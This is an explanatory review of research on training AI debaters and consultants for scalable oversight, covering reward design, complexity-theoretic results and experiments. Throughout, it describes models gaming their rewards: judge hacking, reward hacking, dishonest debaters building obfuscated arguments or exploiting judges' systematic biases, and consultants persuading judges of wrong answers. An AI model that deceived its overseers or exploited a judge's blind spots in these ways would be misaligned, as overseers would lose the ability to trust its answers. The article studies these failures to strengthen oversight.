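# Training AI models to argue: do trained debaters and consultants improve scalable oversight?

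## What debaters and consultants are, and how their training is measured

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks their supervisors cannot easily check. Debate and consultancy are two of its standard protocols. In a debate, two AI models argue against each other, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides who wins. In a consultancy, one model argues for an answer without an opponent. Many experiments with these protocols only measure whether the judge gets more questions right after hearing the arguments. But debate was originally meant for training models, by rewarding a model each time the judge sides with it.

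Methods like this are needed because of how developers already train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce outputs that earn high ratings. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that proposed debate, sorts tasks by how well people can perform or judge them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others, such as making a robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In still other tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for people to notice. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if RLHF raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Using a model as the rater,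 which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), saves money but does not solve this problem.

### One question, argued two ways

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One model, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. A judge who stopped there would pick Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, or until they reach a fixed limit. Alice raises the passport problem because it weakens Bob's case, so the judge can follow the point without having to think of it first.

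In consultancy, only Bob advises the judge, without Alice. He recommends Bali and describes the beaches. In most versions the judge may ask him questions, but a judge who doesn't think of the passport will never hear about it, because Bob gains nothing by bringing it up.

Debaters may speak in turn or at the same time, for one round or several, often under a word limit because model judges tend to favour longer arguments. A bigger difference between experiments is where the answers come from. In the assigned-side version, the experimenter gives each debater one of two answers to defend. In the version for open-ended tasks, a proposer writes its own solution and a critic assesses it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the critic earns a reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, even a correct one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward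 Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree with the proposer, which makes it more of a checker than an opponent.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In the 2018 game, each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge model is asked for its verdict eight separate times, and each debater's reward is its share of the votes. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) instead sets each debater's reward equal to the judge's final confidence in its side.

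The reward is computed without the correct answer. A vote the judge casts by mistake gives the model the same reward as a vote cast for good reasons, so a model can raise its reward by finding better answers and arguments or by learning what fools the judge. The second method is called judge hacking, and the training experiments mainly test whether having an opponent prevents it.

Researchers train these models in several ways. Many projects start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example texts, such as transcripts of human debaters. This teaches it the format and some of the skill of arguing, but the training doesn't depend on whether the model wins or loses.

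In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, each attempt gets a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. In self-play, the model trains this way against a copy of itself.

In preference training, a model learns from pairs of outputs. Arnesen and colleagues had their model write two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate and estimated from the judge's later verdicts which one did better. They then trained the model to favour that speech, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They used a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard algorithm for this kind of training.

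In best-of-N, the researcher samples N outputs and keeps the one that the judge scores highest, without changing the model's weights. With N = 1 there is no selection, and as N grows, the chosen output fits the judge's preferences more closely. The research group Arcadia Alignment uses best-of-N as an inexpensive trial run for reinforcement learning, and regards success there as necessary but not sufficient. Because selection happens separately on each question, best-of-N cannot show whether a trick learned on one question would spread to others.

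### The forms of consultancy

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. Their consultant argues for one of two answers, chosen at random, so it defends the correct one half the time. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the expert is sometimes flatly dishonest and the judge cannot know when. The even split also matches debate, where one of the two answers being defended is always wrong.

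Arnesen and colleagues call this single consultancy. They added two variants to find out what an opponent contributes. In ensembled consultancy, one consultant argues for Bali and another, in a separate session, argues for Alaska, and the experimenter averages the judge's two verdicts. If the judge puts 80% on Bali after hearing the case for Bali, and 70% on Alaska after hearing the case for Alaska, the second verdict leaves 30% for Bali and the average is 55%. Averaging has cancelled out most of the judge's eagerness to agree. In double consultancy, the judge reads both sets of speeches in one transcript, but neither consultant has seen the other's. This differs from debate only in that the consultants can't reply to each other, so the difference in results between the two measures the effect of replying. Both variants were used to test the consultant, which was trained on single consultancy.

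In open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it prefers, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. This also removes a source of unfairness. Elasky and colleagues object that single consultancy looks bad partly because the experimenter has forced the consultant to defend an answer it would never have given. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) conceded much the same about their own results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, calling the assigned-side consultant a likely weak baseline. They paired open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends its preferred answer and the other has to oppose it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which studies how to keep overseers from deferring to an AI adviser, also uses the open form.

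The choice affects how to read the results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites three sets of experiments in which judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had the wrong answer half the time. That test may suit someone worried about a model that lies on purpose, but someone who wants to know whether debate improves on ordinary feedback needs the comparison with open consultancy.

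### Win rate, judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

Win rate is how often a model gets the judge's verdict, whether or not its side is true. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, define it over N questions as

win rate = (1/N) × (number of questions on which the judge picks the model's answer).

Researchers can measure how often a debater wins without knowing which answers are right. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, they have the two debaters swap sides on every question and average the win rates. To compare many debaters at once, they convert win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

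Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the truth. For debate, Khan and colleagues measure it on matches between two copies of the same model. For single consultancy they average over two sessions per question, one for each side. A judge who readily agrees does badly on this average. If the judge sides with the consultant 90% of the time whichever answer it defends, the consultant has a win rate of 90%, and the judge's accuracy is

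0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5,

no better than tossing a coin. More generally, let *a* be the rate at which the judge sides with a consultant who is right, and *b* the rate for one who is wrong. The win rate is (*a* + *b*)/2, while the accuracy is 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2. One depends on the sum and the other on the difference.

| Judge sides with a correct consultant | Judge sides with an incorrect consultant | Win rate | Judge accuracy |
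|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

The second row shows the highest accuracy any judge can reach against a consultant who wins 90% of the time. At a win rate of 100%, accuracy has to be 50%. It follows from arithmetic alone that a single consultant who learns to win nearly always must lower the judge's accuracy. High win rates also occur in practice. Arnesen and colleagues found that an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time before any consultancy training, and they put the figure for the strongest consultants in Khan and colleagues' study at over 90%. They fine-tuned their own judge to remove this tendency.

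Debate has no such ceiling. When a model debates a copy of itself, each copy wins half its matches on average across the two sides, but judge accuracy can still be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Changes in accuracy depend on whether extra skill helps the debater with the true answer more than the debater with the false one.

Proposer accuracy is how often the trained model's own answer is correct. It can be measured only when the model chooses its answer, so studies that assign sides report judge accuracy, and studies of proposers and critics can report both. Proposer accuracy is arguably the more important measure for training because, as Irving and colleagues noted, a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate once training is over. Arcadia Alignment also names proposer accuracy as its final metric and says that judge accuracy is not necessarily what matters.

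A judge can be inaccurate and still reward correct answers more than wrong ones, and it can be accurate without doing so. Suppose a critic attacks so well that correct solutions get three of eight votes and wrong ones get one. By majority vote, the judge rejects every correct solution, but a correct solution still earns 0.375 against 0.125 for a wrong one, so the proposer has a reason to be right. Now suppose a judge endorses everything an already strong model proposes. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the model chose the correct answer on 88% of the reading questions when it could choose freely. A judge who always agreed would also have scored 88%, but the model would have learned nothing, because every answer would have earned the same reward.

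The later papers therefore do not rely on plain accuracy when the model picks its own answer. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two. The judge who always agrees scores zero on the incorrect solutions, which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.47, compared with an accuracy of 0.88. Kenton and colleagues (2026) use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judging and around 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. They count a fall in this coefficient during training as reward hacking.

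### Why the test questions have known answers

All these experiments use questions with known answers, even though the method is meant for questions that nobody can check, because measuring judge accuracy and proposer accuracy requires an answer key. Researchers usually train on the judge's verdicts alone and use the key only for scoring. Kenton and colleagues remark that if a developer had such a key in real use, it would make sense to train on it directly and drop the judge. They do this in a comparison run to see how much a perfect reward would have achieved.

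The answer key also shows whether the answers are still improving or have begun to get worse. A developer who sees only a rising reward cannot tell, and so does not know when to stop training.

When the questions have known answers, the experimenter has to make sure the judge doesn't know them. Michael and colleagues used information asymmetry. The debaters could read a science fiction story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. General knowledge was of little use because the stories were invented, and in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Other teams show the judge everything but use a weaker model as the judge. This is closer to the real worry, which is that a judge may have all the facts and still fail to follow the reasoning. It is unknown whether results from either arrangement carry over to tasks like research planning,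 which have no answer key. Arcadia Alignment argues for starting with checkable tasks because if debate training does not help on those, it almost certainly will not help on vaguer ones.

### Debate without a judge

"Multi-agent debate" is a different method with a similar name. Several models answer a question, read one another's reasoning, revise their answers over several rounds, and choose the final answer by majority vote. The aim is to improve the group's answer. There is no weaker supervisor to persuade, and no model gains from another's mistake.

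People also train models for multi-agent debate. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* describes preference training on whole chains of reasoning, in which the model learns to prefer the majority's reasoning to the minority's. *Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems alone and to debate collaboratively. Both papers report more accurate models. These results are not evidence about whether a weak judge can supervise a strong debater, because neither paper used such a judge, and a mistake shared by most of the models would win the vote.

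In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step, and a judge then rules on the result. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this protocol than with adversarial debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse. The experiment is relevant to oversight because the models had to satisfy an outside judge, but it compared ways of presenting arguments and did not train the models to win.

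## The 2018 proposal to train debaters by self-play, and the theory since

Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a model does best by opening with the true answer, because an equally skilled opponent will find the weak point in any other answer.

The 2018 proposal makes the game zero-sum because debaters with a shared interest could settle on the same lie, and nobody has a definition of honesty from which to compute a reward for being honest. Neither debater has to lie, since both choose their own answers and may choose the same one. The assigned-side experiments depart from the proposal by assigning debaters the answers they must defend.

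Self-play keeps the two debaters equally strong and gives the model an opponent that improves as it does. Irving and colleagues were encouraged by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which became superhuman at Go through self-play. A novice cannot tell whether one of AlphaZero's moves is good, but can watch two copies play to the end and count the score.

For training to succeed, gradient descent also has to find something close to a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hoped it would. They also hoped the resulting model would be about as capable as one trained without safety measures, since developers would otherwise have a reason not to use the method.

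### Narrowing a dispute to one point

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, and loses if they switch to a new line of argument.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are actually 168. She then has to say how many lie below 500 and how many above. The true counts are 95 and 73, and hers must add up to 169, so at least one of hers is wrong. Say she claims 95 and 74. Bob points to the upper half, Alice splits her 74 into counts for below and above 750, and Bob again points to a half with a false count. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and doubling the range would add only one more round. The judge only has to check Alice's additions and test whether that number is prime.

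*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to what a language model might do. One model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value. The first model traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes one call to a software library. In the end they disagree about which version of the library is installed, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

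### Why perfect debaters can reach PSPACE

The formal result uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows as the question gets longer. A polynomial-time computation takes at most some fixed power of the question's length in steps, such as its square or cube. A computation whose steps double with every added symbol soon becomes impractical. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program and ask what it can decide with different kinds of help.

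Without debaters, the judge can answer questions in the class P. If one debater can give it a solution to check, it can also answer questions in the class NP. A completed sudoku, for instance, is easy to check even if it was hard to solve. With two debaters, the judge can decide whether Alice has a statement that holds up against every possible reply from Bob. Each extra turn lets the judge decide a more complicated question of this kind. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

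The judge needs to see only one debate because both sides play perfectly. Alice can answer whatever Bob says if the claim is true, but Bob has a reply that beats her if it is false. The judge can therefore tell from who wins whether the claim is true.

Perfect play requires debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob must always know which half contains the false count. The judge must also apply its rules without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They also point out that in simulations involving chance, a dishonest Alice can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely.

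### The image experiment

The only experiment in the 2018 paper that produced results used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that was never given a whole image. Irving and colleagues trained it in advance to recognise digits from either four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels. It got 48.2% right with four pixels and 59.4% with six.

The debaters saw the full image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could not lie about a pixel's value, but they could choose pixels that were misleading. In the main version, the liar had to name its digit at the start, and the judge picked the more likely of the two claimed digits. Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the honest debater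 only if it won all nine. In a harder version, the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate figures are averages over who moves first. Moving second is an advantage, especially when the liar has not committed to an answer in advance. In that case, with four pixels, an honest debater who moved first won only 51.0% of the time, barely above the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

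These results provide little evidence about trained language models, because the debaters were not trained. They chose each pixel by tree search, trying 10,000 continuations per move and using the judge itself to score the outcomes. A language model has to learn from past debates what will convince a judge, and it can invent facts, whereas these debaters could only reveal real pixels. Irving and colleagues also compared debate with random pixels, not with pixels chosen by a single adviser, so the gain may come partly from having an informed player choose what the judge sees. The experiment does show that near-optimal play can favour the truth even when the judge is poor.

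When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits. In debates, the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, probably because the honest debater was not allowed to reveal a black pixel where an 8 would have had a stroke.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on tests in which people debated physics problems before human judges. Dishonest debaters found plenty of tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later pick whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has been said since. But they had no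 remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there is a mistake but neither knows where it is.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but doesn't find the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She only needs to show that it has no factor up to its square root, so she splits that range in two and claims that neither half contains one. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to know which. If he picks the wrong half, every claim Alice makes from then on is true. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about 1,024 halvings, so Bob's chance of reaching the factor by guessing is about one in 2^1,024.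 Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the judge can't get that information from her.

The judge cannot solve this by siding with whoever says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct argument. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in a dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano wrote out some honest arguments for comparison and found that the judge would often need to be at least 99% sure of an individual step to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable to ask of a person.

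They doubted that the RSA example would fool anyone in practice, since an honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They worried more that they could build such arguments for every physics question they had studied, and that these looked just like honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a supporting claim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats the process. After enough such claims, the debater has probably been allowed to assume several false things and can use them to defend the answer.

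This removes most of the benefit expected from the PSPACE theorem. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, when debaters have limited power, a judge can rely only on arguments in which random checking would find a flaw. Such arguments are either short or robust enough to hold up despite a few mistakes. Two later protocols build on these exceptions.

### Doubly-efficient debate: writing out every step

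Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied with *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their approach, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and Bob looks for a bad one. Alice can no longer make her argument about RSA-2048, because she would have to write out around 2^1,024 steps. The protocol is doubly efficient because the honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays fixed as the problem gets longer. For example, a developer training a model to write contracts would show the human rater the same small number of sentences however long the contract was. The guarantee also covers human judgements that vary at random.

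Training would have to produce a debater that can write the full argument and an opponent that can check all of it, which may not be feasible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's own reasoning can be short even when the version a person could judge is too long for the model to write. In the software example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similar protocols with one prover and no opponent, which would remove the need to train a second debater.

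### Prover-estimator debate: putting a probability on each claim

The 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues again splits arguments into parts, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down further, and the process repeats until a human judges the last claim.

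Alice earns points when she correctly says whether Bob's probability for a claim is too high or too low, and she earns more when his error is larger. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Before the last round, the protocol measures Bob's error by comparing his probability for the claim with the one implied by his estimates for its parts.

Suppose Alice offers five subclaims and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob gives each an 80% chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by 20 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he will be off by at most four points. Alice therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument. Similarly, a code reviewer who suspects a bug but can't find it can give the author's claims low probabilities until the author supplies enough tests to support them.

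The main theorem has two parts. The first is soundness, which means that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her average reward low unless she usually gives the right answer. He can do this with estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth. He needs more computing power than she does, and the proof's bound on how much more rises about eightfold with each additional subclaim per round. The factor behind this growth is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each round can use only a few subclaims.

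The second part, completeness, is that an honest Alice can win if two assumptions hold. The first is that she can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. The second is stability, which means that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of 20 subclaims is false has ρ = 20.

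Without stability, Bob can defeat a correct argument by giving somewhat low probabilities to many subclaims. The protocol then rejects some true answers, but it remains sound, meaning it doesn't accept false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they think people should distrust arguments that depend on many uncertain judgements all being exactly right. The first version of their theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrected the definition. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety argument that depends on debate training with guarantees of this kind.

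### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how little a judge can read and still get the answer right. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read from the question and transcript combined.

The judge needs to read only a few bits because Bob can say where to look. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob gives the position of a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. If there are 1,024 steps, each a simple logical operation, the position takes 10 bits. The judge reads those and three more, which are Alice's result for that step and its two inputs. With a million steps, the total rises from 13 bits to 23. The paper proves that for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

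Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit question needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem is. That is roughly the minimum for any problem whose answer depends on every bit of the question, and their formula can give a higher number. It gives about 63 if the number of steps needed to check the debate is the cube of the question's length. The judge still reads very little, but Alice must first write out the entire computation, and the proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open whether the result holds with weaker debaters or with a language model as the judge.

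Reading a single bit is also much easier than judging whether a step in an argument is sound. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) instead counts the questions a human must answer, which is closer to the effort that oversight would require.

### Judges who make predictable mistakes

A small number of judgements is enough only if those judgements are right. Asking a judge several times and taking the majority helps when the mistakes are random, but not when the judge makes the same mistake every time, and a debater can learn to exploit a repeated mistake. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of steps but always wrong about one kind. The judge would score very well on a random sample of steps. But the debaters decide which step the judge sees, and a dishonest one can try to make every debate end on a step of that kind.

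*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a 2026 theory paper by Voudouris and colleagues showed that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues went on to test the jury idea. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), about 62% of human judges sided with the debater who exploited a cognitive bias, and few of them noticed it.

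A judge's average accuracy is therefore not enough information for training. The developer also needs to know whether the judge makes errors that a debater could find and exploit repeatedly, because reinforcement learning is good at finding such errors.

### From the theorems to training

The theorems establish which strategies exist or what happens at equilibrium, but they don't guarantee that training will get there. Irving and colleagues worried that self-play could cycle. Both debaters might learn to be honest and, with no lies to expose, lose the ability to expose them. One could then go back to lying and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier versions only sometimes prevents this.

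Debaters that play almost optimally may still be far from honest. In Go, a player who is behind will often start a risky fight, because losing by a large margin is no worse than losing by a small one. A debater who is losing might lie for the same reason.

The 2025 theorem allows for only slightly imperfect play. It guarantees that the prover will answer correctly more than 1 − 5ε of the time if neither side could gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy, where d is the depth of the debate. With the drug example's ρ of 4 and a depth of five, guaranteeing 90% correct answers requires an ε of 0.02. Neither side may then be able to gain more than about five millionths of a point, when the last round alone can be worth a whole point. The assumptions about stability and about what Alice knows can fail on only about five questions in a million. Training might work under looser conditions,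 but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a developer could tell whether training had succeeded from the average reward of Alice, the prover, without knowing the right answers. In ordinary debate training, a developer can't tell this from the reward. But the test only works if Bob is nearly as good as he can be, because Alice could earn a high reward with wrong answers against a badly trained Bob.

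Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models on prover-estimator debate. They used Meta's open Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, and questions about long reading passages. Stronger models took the place of the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the prover by reinforcement learning and the estimator directly on the stronger models' verdicts about each subclaim.

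Neither the prover nor the estimator clearly learned its role. In the run with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. With the larger models, the reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

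Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or collapsed into uninformative play. Their measurements don't really support the claim about exploitation, because the small prover they tracked barely changed from the starting model. They kept the debates shallow and did not test for obfuscated arguments. They do not think the result refutes the theory, and it can't, because the theorem concerns near-optimal players and these models never got close to that level.

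## The first attempts to make debaters more persuasive, 2022 to 2024

The early experiments, which began with arguments written by people, tested whether arguments help a judge at all. Most of this research used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Researchers picked hard questions and, for each, kept only the correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

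### Written arguments that made no difference

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to argue for correct and wrong answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotations from the story. When a judge picked their answer, writers earned a bonus of ten cents if it was correct and fifty cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

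The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the story themselves. Sometimes they saw only the story, sometimes the quotations as well, and sometimes the quotations and the arguments. About half the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers had found the most tempting. On these questions, adding quotations raised the judges' accuracy from 68.0% to 73.3%, but adding arguments as well did not raise it further (71.7%). Of the 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 had stopped reading the arguments or never started, often because they found the arguments misleading.

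Each writer had worked without seeing the opposing argument, so nobody pointed out the flaws in it. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals. It also used better judges, keeping the top 16 of 32 from a trial round, and allowed them up to five minutes per judgement. Accuracy was 74.8% without arguments, 72.8% with opening arguments and 72.2% once judges had also read the rebuttals. The differences were not statistically significant. Judges could also decline to answer. When the researchers changed the scoring so that judges could expect to gain from answering only if they were at least 75% sure, those who had read everything gave about 4.9 right answers for each wrong one, the same as judges who saw no arguments.

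These judges needed a debater less than the judges in Irving and colleagues' proposal did. They could look things up in the story, and they couldn't ask the writers anything.

### Human debaters against GPT-4

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Judges could question the debaters after each round and decide when to stop. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software marked as genuine. A consultant could write twice as much, so that judges got the same amount of text per round in both protocols.

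| Who argued | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The difference was statistically significant for human debaters (p = 0.04) but not for GPT-4. The judges lost points for every extra round, which discouraged them from waiting until the debaters had revealed most of the story. The average human debate revealed only 3.5% of it.

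GPT-4 was a poor debater. It used less than half as many quotations as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated its earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at defending false answers as a consultant. Judges were right 60% of the time when a human consultant defended a false answer and 87% of the time when GPT-4 did. They were right less often, 74% of the time, when GPT-4 defended the true answer. Its consultancies therefore look good in the table mainly because it usually failed to deceive the judge.

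Michael and colleagues concluded that as debaters become more skilled, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. The judges' mistakes fit this conclusion. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed useful evidence that a better debater would have found. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a better consultant would hide it more effectively.

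But the conclusion comes from comparing only two levels of skill, and people and GPT-4 differ in more than skill. For example, GPT-4's developers had trained it to be honest, which may be why it lied badly. The researchers also added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the project, after the group of debaters had changed. A better test needed a range of debaters who differed mainly in persuasiveness, which training could produce.

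### Anthropic trains a debater and a judge

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described what seems to have been the first attempt to train language models to debate for oversight. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, the models had failed to respond to their opponents and had lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore had each debater write a single opening statement without seeing its opponent's, so it could only try to answer objections by anticipating them.

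Training started from a fine-tuned version of Claude 2, which wrote the arguments for both answers. A judge model read both arguments without seeing the story and gave each answer a raw score, called a logit. The reward for each argument was its answer's score minus the other answer's score. If the judge gave answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 0.5, the argument for A earned 1.5 and the argument for B earned −1.5. Radhakrishnan at first added a reward from a preference model, which rates text for general quality, but found that the judge's scores were enough.

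In a further run, Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, by showing it the correct answers. The run used 1,586 questions for training and another 500 for testing. For comparison, a "blind" judge got the same training but saw only the question and the two answers.

| Training step | Judge who read the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

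The debater became more persuasive. Later versions beat earlier ones, and best-of-N selection improved them further. But judges were not noticeably more accurate when the debaters were stronger. The rise in accuracy in the table comes from training the judge, since each figure is an average over debaters of all strengths. Even that rise is a little uncertain, because Radhakrishnan reported no significance test and an accuracy of about 75% on 500 questions has a standard error of roughly two percentage points.

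Radhakrishnan thought the models were probably not yet capable enough for debating skill to make a difference, and that training on more tasks would help most. The format may also have been responsible. When neither debater can answer the other, learning to argue better may make a model more convincing on the false side by as much as on the true side.

The judge's improvement depended on an answer key. To get around this, Radhakrishnan proposed training the judge on tasks with known answers, then stopping its training and training only the debater on a new task. If the judge's verdicts on the new task became more accurate, that would be much stronger evidence for debate.

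### Choosing the most persuasive of 16 arguments

Khan and colleagues produced a range of debaters without training any, mainly by using best-of-N. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest debater, wrote 16 versions of each argument. A second copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, read each version next to a placeholder reply from the opponent: "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong." The researchers kept the version that made the second copy most likely to pick the debater's answer.

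They also tried critique-and-refine, in which a critic with access to the story suggested several improvements to a debater's argument, another model picked the most helpful suggestion, and the debater rewrote the argument. Critique-and-refine was less persuasive than best-of-N. Debates had three rounds, and software checked the quotations against the story.

The researchers combined these methods with four language models to make 20 debaters and entered them in a tournament. Each debater received one Elo rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. Debaters did better with correct answers, and the advantage grew with their overall rating. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions, and the judge was right more often when the debater had a higher rating.

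Selecting consultants for persuasiveness, by contrast, helped them more when they were defending a wrong answer, so the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room for improvement in arguing for wrong ones.

The main comparison used the best-of-16 debaters and consultants.

| What the judge had | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
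|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

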